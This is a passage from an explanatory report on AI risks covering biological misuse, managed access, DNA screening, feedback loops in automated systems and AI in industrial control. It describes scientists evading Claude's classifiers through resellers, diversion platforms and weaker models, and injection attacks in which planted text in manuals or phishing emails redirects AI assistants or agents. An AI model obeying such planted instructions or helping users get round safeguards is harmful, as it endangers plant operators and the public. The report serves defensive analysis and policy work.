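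Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The models made no detectable difference to this main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

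The group with models seemed to make somewhat more partial progress. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated their advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main comparison.

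Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skills such as sterile handling that people learn by watching and practising. But the models also often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for one of the central tasks, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, which found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' transcripts. If a lack of practical skill were the only obstacle, more accurate models would change little, but if bad advice was part of the problem, uplift could grow as the advice improves.

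The trial's models are now old. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Anthropic reports that its evaluations clearly placed Opus 4 below the level at which a model could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

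The researchers used models without safety classifiers, so participants had fewer obstacles than ordinary customers. But they were novices with four hours' training in how to use the models, and more practised users might have got more out of them. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real project would require. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models joined to tools that automate laboratory work. They tested people using a chatbot, and the uplift from combining planner, designer and robot remains largely untested.

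### Skilled users and ambiguous research

The people in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. Their work was *dual-use*, meaning the same knowledge could support a medicine or a weapon. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The grant was for experiments, to be done at a military research institute, that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request led investigators to the platform that diverted refused questions to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

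In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about avian influenza. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. The classifiers did not stop the research, but they limited how much the models added to it.

The other three cases involved requests that the classifiers let through. In about an hour, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated goal was to weaken a virus, but the findings could also interest someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen its effects. Two other researchers used Claude to help redesign toxins and venom molecules, largely with medical aims. Anthropic had built its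 classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it didn't cover most of this work.

These cases show that skilled researchers want frontier models and will evade controls to get them, but not that anyone made a weapon. Anthropic says it does not consider them evidence of an imminent threat. It chose the most notable cases to publish. A separate 30-day search of activity associated with hostile states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before release, called them "chilling". Other outsiders can check little, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques to protect the scientists.

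### Managed access

A vaccine developer and a weapons programme can send the same request, so reading it more closely will not always show which of them sent it. Anthropic drew this conclusion from the toxin cases, and now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, alongside filters on the riskiest content.

*Managed access* means giving a powerful tool only to users whom the provider has identified and approved, often in tiers. It differs from permissions inside a software system, which limit what a component can do for any user. The public might get a version that refuses most questions about dangerous organisms. A researcher whose employer and project the provider has verified might get fuller answers, and a handful of partners might get a version with few restrictions. The provider keeps logs at every tier so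 it can investigate suspicious patterns and withdraw access. In a risk report, Anthropic lists access controls as one of several safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, along with real-time classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring and threat intelligence.

Providers can also release one model in versions with different safeguards, so two customers using the same underlying model can have quite different abilities available to them. Anthropic first did this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It gave Fable 5 safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions and kept Mythos 5 from the general public. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, follow the same arrangement. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers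 would get the full cyber functions.

Suppliers of physical materials can manage access too. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA by mail order. Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a careful supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Until recently, this screening was voluntary in the United States. Gammack calls it largely an honour system, because a company that skips the check avoids its costs and may win the order.

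On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy, with penalties, on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy them only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

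The policy also covers *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must not run any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

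Remote laboratories could adopt much of this. They could verify customers, ask what an experiment is for, compare designs with lists of dangerous sequences and keep records of what the robots did. The November policy covers suppliers of DNA and synthesizers, so it may not cover a laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes an American proposal that names cloud laboratories, but the proposal restricts investment in certain foreign companies and sets no rules for customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends risk-based approval, independent review and audit logs for biological design work. The same measures would make sense wherever a design goes straight to a robot.

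### What managed access cannot reach

Identity checks do not limit who can use *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on private hardware. No provider sees the requests, and users can often remove the safeguards. Anthropic says its own safeguards do not carry over to a model that another AI lab trains on Claude's answers without permission. One of the weapons developers it banned had already connected their software to a privately hosted model.

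The usual reply is that a person with an open model still needs materials. A DNA supplier's check works the same way regardless of which model, if any, produced the design. I know of no comparable check on tasks done entirely on a computer, such as writing malicious code, so the reply is much stronger for biology than for hacking. Restricting the most capable models may still delay misuse, unless open models of similar ability soon follow.

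Accounts are also easy to disguise. The platform for life scientists hid its users behind intermediaries and new identities, and one reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Checking users' institutions would make this harder, but it would help less when a scientist really does work at a respectable institute and their superiors have an undisclosed purpose. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

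Honest researchers bear most of the burden of screening. Gammack concedes that it is costly and delays some orders. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the new American policy to give biosafety officers much extra work, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Small, little-known laboratories could also find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy. Defenders of screening answer that checking the few suspicious orders is less intrusive than limiting research itself. In a June 2026 letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening mandatory, describing it as one of the least restrictive measures available. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, by Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which include cheap and easy access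 for legitimate customers and screening by more than 80 per cent of suppliers.

The screening has gaps. The American policy does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for checks. Esvelt worries that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers so that none sees anything suspicious, a physical version of the split-task problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older benchtop machines remain in use because the policy only encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back. She adds that people can modify organisms without ordering new DNA. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats may also miss a sequence that AI has redesigned without changing its function.

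Some of these gaps have plausible remedies. NIST is to test screening programs and suppliers with simulated attacks, but it has no assured funding for the work. A Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene-synthesis providers, regardless of who pays for the research (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might follow if they had to screen in order to sell in the United States. Orders split among companies are harder to deal with because someone would have to compare them across suppliers, and customers' designs are often trade secrets.

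## How automated systems drive each other into escalation or disorder

Two automated systems can do damage together when each reacts to what the other does, even if nobody misuses them and each has only the authority its owner intended. The two form a *feedback loop*, in which each system's actions affect the input it later receives. An engineer who tests either system alone is unlikely to find the problem, because the test leaves out the other system.

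### Loop gain

Suppose two hostile countries patrol opposite sides of a strait, and each lets software set the number of its patrols. Country A's system responds with 1.1 times the activity it detects, and country B's with 1.2 times. Though neither ratio looks aggressive, one extra patrol by B leads to 1.1 extra patrols by A, which lead to 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 extra patrols by B. This product is the *loop gain*, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it passes round the loop. After ten rounds the disturbance has grown by a factor of 1.32¹⁰, or about 16. A sensor error that registered a nonexistent patrol would start the same growth.

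If A responds with 0.9 times what it detects and B with 1.05 times, the loop gain is 0.945, and only 57 per cent of the disturbance remains after ten rounds. B still overreacts, but A underreacts enough to more than offset it. Repeated disturbances can still build up when the gain is just below one. If a new disturbance of the same size arrives in every round, the remainders add up to about 18 times a single disturbance, or 1/(1 − 0.945).

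The length of a round determines how much time people have to intervene. The sixteenfold growth takes ten days if each round lasts a day, which gives ministers time to telephone each other, but only five minutes if each round lasts 30 seconds. Real systems eventually run out of boats or ammunition, but they can do a lot of harm before that.

Delay can slow escalation when each side's reaction adds to the other's, but it can cause instability in a loop that is supposed to correct errors. For example, two battery controllers might serve a small power grid that suddenly runs 10 megawatts short. In each round, each controller changes its battery's output by 60 per cent of the imbalance it measures. With fresh measurements, they add 12 megawatts in total, which leaves a surplus of 2, then a shortage of 0.4. With measurements that are one round old, they keep correcting a shortage that has already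 gone. The grid swings to a surplus of 14 megawatts, then a shortage of 19, then a surplus of more than 25. One controller alone would have settled down, even with the old measurements. Faster controllers make the swings worse if the measurements stay as slow as before, because they make more corrections before they can measure the effect of the first.

### Richardson's arms race

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson applied similar reasoning to arms races in *Arms and Insecurity*, a book that appeared in 1960, after his death. Let x and y be the levels of arms in two countries, usually measured by spending, and let t be time:

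dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The positive numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers a and b, also positive, measure restraint from the cost and fatigue of keeping the arms a country already has. The constants g and h represent grievances that make a country arm regardless of what its rival does, and they are negative if goodwill outweighs grievance.

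The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. To find out whether the countries return to this balance after a disturbance, let u and v be the distances of x and y from it. The grievances then cancel:

du/dt = −au + kv

dv/dt = lu − bv

Suppose both distances change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is a growth rate. Substituting this gives (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

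This equation has two real solutions, because (a − b)² + 4kl is positive. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If kl < ab, the product is positive, so both solutions are negative, every disturbance dies out and the balance is stable. If kl > ab, one solution is positive and the distance from the balance grows exponentially.

Dividing by ab turns this into (k/a)(l/b) < 1. The ratio k/a is how much the first country eventually adds for each unit its rival holds, so the product of the two ratios is a loop gain. With ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, the gain is again 1.32. Grievances affect where the balance lies but not whether it is stable.

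In these equations, automation could also affect an arms race in two ways. If it made all four coefficients k, l, a and b ten times larger, the stability condition would stay the same, but a runaway race would go ten times as fast. If it strengthened only the reactions, k and l, while restraint still came from annual budgets and voter fatigue, it could make a stable pair unstable. For example, a 10 per cent rise in both k and l would raise a loop gain of 0.945 to 1.14, above the stability limit of 1.

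Richardson said his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. They leave out bargaining, allies, new kinds of weapons, misperception, delay and any upper limit on spending. They also do not model the decision to attack, and scholars still disagree about whether arms races make war more likely. The assumption that nobody stops to think is a serious weakness in a model of governments, but it is a fairly good fit for software that follows fixed rules.

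### The Flash Crash

Financial markets provide better data on such loops than armies do, because exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

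Prices were already falling on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect against losses on shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

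Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold contracts for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while buying and selling nearly 140,000 in total. The mutual fund's program set its selling rate by trading volume, so this trading made it sell faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier orders. At 9 per cent of volume, the program's sales grow from minute to minute whenever each contract it sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute.

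As other buyers became scarce, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-Mini had by then fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and that it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23. During the pause traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none until it reopened with an auction. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices climbed, so the recovery did not depend on the program stopping. The CFTC and SEC staffs reported that selling pressure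 eased and buyers returned during the pause. This plausibly explains the recovery, though a single event cannot show what would have happened without the pause.

The five-second trading pause applied only to the futures market, and many individual shares were still falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to switch off after extreme price moves so that staff could check for bad data. This was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that few buyers remained. Some orders were then filled at placeholder quotes, at prices of a penny or $100,000 a share. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

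Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower participants. The later journal version found that these traders had followed the same pattern while prices were falling as on the three days before, so their programs did not have to malfunction to worsen the crash. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Others dispute how much blame the mutual fund deserves. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, while another study found that half of its orders did. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, which American authorities said had contributed to the crash.

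### Knight Capital

A system can also run out of control without an opponent if it loses the feedback that should stop it. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in American listed shares, lost over $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg divided a customer's order into small ones and sent them to the market until a counter showed the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

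In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation switch. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached Power Peg.

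Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales (sales of shares it did not own). In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

People were present throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen displayed no limits and could not stop an order. The technology team tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power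 Peg too.

### Circuit breakers and checks before trading

A *circuit breaker* is a rule or device that halts automated activity when it passes a set limit. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was not large enough to trigger them. Regulators then added halts for individual shares. Since 2013 exchanges have also rejected trades outside a price band that moves with the market. If a share's price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, they pause trading in that share for five minutes.

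These halts can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading more than a thousand times, often in funds that hold many different shares. Traders could not easily judge a fund's value while trading in some of its holdings was also paused. The market-wide breaker is simpler because it stops all share trading at once, as it did for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, limits the orders that one participant can send to an exchange. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits before they reach the exchange. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

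The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it, but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. For example, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no automatic control enforced it. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC noted in its order that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

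Working controls of this kind would probably have stopped Knight within minutes. They would have done less on 6 May 2010, when the mutual fund's sales were intentional and the trouble came from how other programs reacted to them. Stopping that kind of loop requires a trading halt that applies to everyone.

### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, applied the comparison to weapons in his book *Army of None* (2018) and warned of a "flash war". That year, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a white paper on military AI. ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* reports that he was most concerned that failures in automated systems could accidentally start or escalate a conflict.

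A force that reacts sooner may win an engagement, so each side has a reason to automate. Each also keeps its software secret, so nobody can test the two systems together before they meet in the field. One system may then mistake an ambiguous movement for an attack, and the exchange could escalate faster than commanders can follow. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* adds that human approval may not help much, because a commander with only minutes to decide may accept whatever the system recommends.

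Markets show convincingly that ordinary programs, all working correctly, can together produce an extreme result. But markets have protections that war lacks. Every E-Mini order passed through one exchange, which could stop them all at once, and exchanges cancelled the worst share trades that evening. Falling prices also attract buyers, which slows the fall. Adversaries have no shared authority or mechanism that can halt both sides, and nobody can reverse a missile strike.

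*Preventing a flash war* proposes that states agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to pause or scale back attacks if the metric rose too quickly, while surveillance continued. The essay concedes that this could favour an aggressor who reaches its goals without triggering the restrictions, and suggests that the metric account for subtler aggression. Verification looks like a greater obstacle. The essay cites the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Inspectors can count and seal chemical stocks, but a state could remove a pause from its software minutes after they left. The two sides would also have to agree on the data during a battle, when each has good reason to deceive the other.

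The comparison with markets also exaggerates the speed of the danger. Programs can trade thousands of contracts in seconds, but aircraft need minutes or hours to arrive, ships need days, and armies need weeks to mobilise. Munitions also run out. These delays give people time to find out what happened and order a halt, so a large land war is very unlikely to begin and end at machine speed. A short engagement between air defences or drones is easier to imagine. It could be over in seconds, and the deaths could then lead governments to choose a slower war.

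A state can also reduce the danger without a referee or the other side's agreement, because loop gain is the product of both sides' responses. In the strait, country A responds with 1.1 times what it detects, so the disturbance fades if B sets its software to respond with less than about 0.9 times what it detects. But B cannot always distinguish an accidental exchange from a real attack, and it may lose the battle if it responds weakly to a real attack.

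There is no public record of two automated weapons systems escalating a conflict in this way, and nobody has published a measured loop gain for any pair of military systems. The idea of a flash war therefore remains an inference from financial markets and the general behaviour of feedback loops.

### Interacting AI agents

Physical limits do little to slow escalation in computer networks. *Before It's Too Late*, an essay by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a hypothetical scenario in which two states use AI agents for cyber attack and defence. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive intrusions succeed more often, and the defending agent that active defence works better than passive protection. Each would then give the other a reason to go further. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026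 were working together rather than against each other, but their use of a shared message board shows how quickly agents can influence one another.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) examines what happens when AI agents replace people as the links in a network. Agents are easy to copy, act quickly, and can connect to many more systems than a person can, so the network becomes larger, faster and denser. An agent can work as intended when developers test it alone and still contribute to harm across the network.

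A small experiment on 100 news articles illustrates how errors accumulate when a model repeatedly rewrites text. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and the older model GPT-3.5 rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to below 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. The loss at each step was only about 6 per cent, which might well pass a check on a single rewrite. Current models would probably lose less, but the errors would still accumulate.

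Harmful instructions can spread similarly. The report cites a 2024 experiment in which one manipulated image "infected" a simulated network of up to a million agents through their ordinary exchanges. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, which indicates a loop with a gain above one. If the number of infected agents doubled every round, infecting a million would take about 20 rounds.

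Agents that share a model pose a further danger. Because few companies can afford to build the most capable models, many agents are likely to depend on the same ones and share their weaknesses. Thousands of agents might then misread an event in the same way at once, much as many firms' programs withdrew from the market together on 6 May 2010. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, introducing updates gradually and monitoring for correlated behaviour. Variety would help prevent shared errors, but it would not by itself stop an escalation loop, since the two systems in the strait could come from different makers.

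Expert surveys suggest that the pressure to deploy quickly is itself a hazard. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. Assuming no additional safeguards, the experts gave an average 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. They named finance and national security among the most vulnerable sectors. The figures summarise opinion, and Saeri and colleagues caution against treating them as real-world frequencies.

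Simulation could provide firmer evidence. Experiments in which language models play states in a crisis already explore how models choose, but predicting how a real network would behave also requires simulating its connections, delays and limits. Hammond and colleagues note that a simulation must be faithful enough to predict anything and simple enough to run, and they suggest using smaller models in place of expensive ones. A stock exchange could plausibly require its members to take part in such a test, but rival armed forces running one would have to guess at each other's software.

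## AI connected to power, water and other industrial control systems

Most feedback loops in a power station or a waterworks keep conditions steady, and engineers tune them so that disturbances die out. An AI component is usually added to a plant that already runs without it. The danger it adds depends on where it is connected and on what would still stop the machinery if its output were wrong.

### Controllers and safety systems

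In a steam boiler, a sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a small, rugged computer called a *controller*. Many times a second, the controller compares the reading with a target, the *setpoint*, and adjusts the fuel supply. An operator sees the pressure on a screen, gets an alarm if it leaves the normal range, and can change the setpoint or control the fuel valve manually.

A separate safety system guards against mistakes by the controller and the operator. It has its own pressure sensor, simple logic and valve, and its only function is to cut off the fuel when the pressure reaches a fixed limit. Many boilers also have a spring-loaded relief valve that works without electronics. A faulty or hacked controller can then ruin a day's production without bursting the boiler, provided the safety system really is separate. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical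 plant in Saudi Arabia with malware later named Triton. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, but someone able to reprogram them could also have switched off the protection.

Engineers call industrial control systems *operational technology*, to distinguish them from the information technology in offices. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which describes where AI is typically used. Predictive models run mostly in the plant's controllers and the systems that supervise them, while language models run mostly on the business network, sometimes using data exported from the plant. Some suppliers now build AI into their devices, which may then need an internet connection.

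### What goes wrong at each point of entry

| AI's job | Its output is false | Its output is late | Someone manipulates it | How the error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Operators start too few generators or replace sound parts | They have to find power at short notice | An attacker alters the data to cause a shortage | Neighbours lend their reserves and have none left |
| Sorting alarms | Operators miss a real fault or chase a false one | They hear of a fault after it has reached other equipment | An attacker hides an intrusion | Nobody warns the neighbouring plants |
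| Advising operators | An operator takes a plausible but wrong step | The advice fits conditions that have passed | Text planted in a manual changes the advice | Other staff and programs reuse it |
| Changing settings | Machinery runs badly before anyone notices | Corrections arrive out of step and cause swings | An attacker steers the machinery | Connected equipment reacts at once |

A forecasting error that is harmless when one utility makes it can be serious when several make it at once. Suppose five neighbouring utilities each keep 80 megawatts in reserve. If one of them underestimates demand by 100 megawatts, it uses its own reserve and borrows 20 from the others. If all five use the same AI forecasting model and it makes that mistake for each of them, they are 500 megawatts short with 400 in reserve, and have to disconnect some customers.

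Alarm sorting poses a different problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a control room gets 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 matter. A model that flags 99 per cent of the important messages and only 1 per cent of the others will produce about 100 false alarms and 10 real ones. Operators may stop taking its warnings seriously. If engineers make the model less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will miss more real faults.

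When an AI tool only gives advice, a person still makes the decision, but may have little time or independent information to judge the advice. When the tool changes settings directly, even that check is gone. CISA and its partners warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice, and that AI may be too slow for the strict timing some equipment needs. Limits on the setpoint help only partly, because a setting can be within the permitted range and still be wrong for the town, as the assistant's choice of pressure was in the imagined water utility.

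### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that did not involve AI cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The 2004 final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes in detail how operators lost track of the failure as it spread.

At 2:14 p.m. a software fault stopped the alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The control-room screens did not show the failure, so the operators took the silence to mean nothing was wrong. Technicians restarted the failed servers but did not tell the operators or check that the alarms worked again. When a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly gone out, FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm that matched the report.

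Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The regional coordinator had a program that could have revealed the danger, but an analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgotten to switch them back on. Just before 4:06, a protective relay disconnected another major line because the overload produced readings like those of a short circuit. The failure then spread across several states and into Canada in about seven minutes. According to the task force, cutting roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the failure spread could have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand.

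An AI alarm sorter that fails silently would put operators in the same position. A simple precaution is to send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and display a warning if it doesn't arrive. A sorter that delivers the test alarms but misjudges real ones is harder to detect because the system appears to work, so operators also need some readings that don't go through the sorter.

### How much evidence there is

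*SoK* (2026), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues from the Australian research agency CSIRO, is the broadest recent survey of the research. They searched academic databases, conference proceedings, and government and industry reports, mainly for work from January 2015 to January 2026. They kept 226 of the 250 records they screened, choosing those that dealt with AI and security in critical infrastructure or a similar safety-critical setting. They sorted these sources using 50 questions on five topics, and one source could count under several topics.

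Thapa and colleagues count 157 sources on new abilities for attackers and defenders, 65 on ways to corrupt data or models before installation, 40 on who really controls the outcome, and 35 on an organisation's capacity to respond. The smallest group, with 23 sources, covers failures that spread from one system to another, the danger that matters most for a large blackout. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that AI-related failures of this kind are hard to observe and validate, and caution that their counts measure published evidence, not how often incidents occur.

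The review reports that operators are adopting AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing, partly through *shadow AI*, meaning tools that staff use without approval. For example, a technician might paste a fault report into a public chatbot and type its answer into the control system. An inventory of official AI projects would not include that connection. The review did not survey installations, so it cannot show how many utilities use AI or how many let it change settings.

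Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on an electricity company. The attacker corrupts a source that the company's AI assistant reads, and the assistant recommends a switching step that is plausible but unsafe. A tired operator accepts it, which strains neighbouring systems, while other programs keep using the same false information.

One proposal is to give AI limited and reversible authority by default wherever an action is risky or hard to undo. An assistant might begin with read-only access, then draft changes for approval, and only later make small changes that software can roll back. The proposal also includes judging safeguards by how long it takes to contain unsafe behaviour after it starts. A monitor that detects a fault in one second is of little use if the operator needs ten minutes to work out what the warning means. The case for this approach rests mainly on engineering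 reasoning, since there are few public incidents to test it against. It is still persuasive, because a reversible error does much less harm than an irreversible one, even if nobody knows how often either will occur.

### What the security agencies advise

CISA and its partners arrange their advice under four principles. All of it is voluntary.

Under the principle "Understand AI", the agencies ask operators to learn how models fail before installing them. For example, a model can become less accurate when a plant changes its process, because the data no longer resemble the training data. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also want staff to keep their manual skills and to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature reading or the sound of a machine.

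"Consider AI Use in the OT Domain" (OT stands for operational technology) covers whether a plant needs AI and on what terms. The agencies suggest first considering any established method that does the job. Their example is a model that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25 per cent, with few false alarms. Buyers should ask suppliers where a product contains AI, whether it can run without a constant internet connection, and how to switch the AI off. Plant data should go out to the model so that the model needs no standing access to the plant.

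Under "Establish AI Governance and Assurance Frameworks", the agencies recommend assigning responsibility for each system and testing it away from live equipment before it goes into service. Operators should decide in advance how poorly the AI may perform before the plant returns to conventional automation. These steps are difficult in practice because current technical standards for AI are mostly written for office systems.

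The last principle, on oversight and failsafes, covers daily operation. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, record their inputs and outputs, and log their actions under an identity clearly distinct from a person's. A human should take part in critical decisions, and staff should practise bypassing or replacing the AI. The agencies state that humans remain responsible for safety.

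In May 2026 most of the same agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which gives guidance on AI agents. One of its examples is an agent that monitors email and downloads malware by following instructions in a phishing message. The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents in stages and confine them to low-risk tasks, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary (2026). Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* adds that agents should not get broad or unrestricted access to critical systems, and Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that a person should still approve high-impact actions. Letting an agent adjust pumps on its own would be hard to reconcile with this advice.

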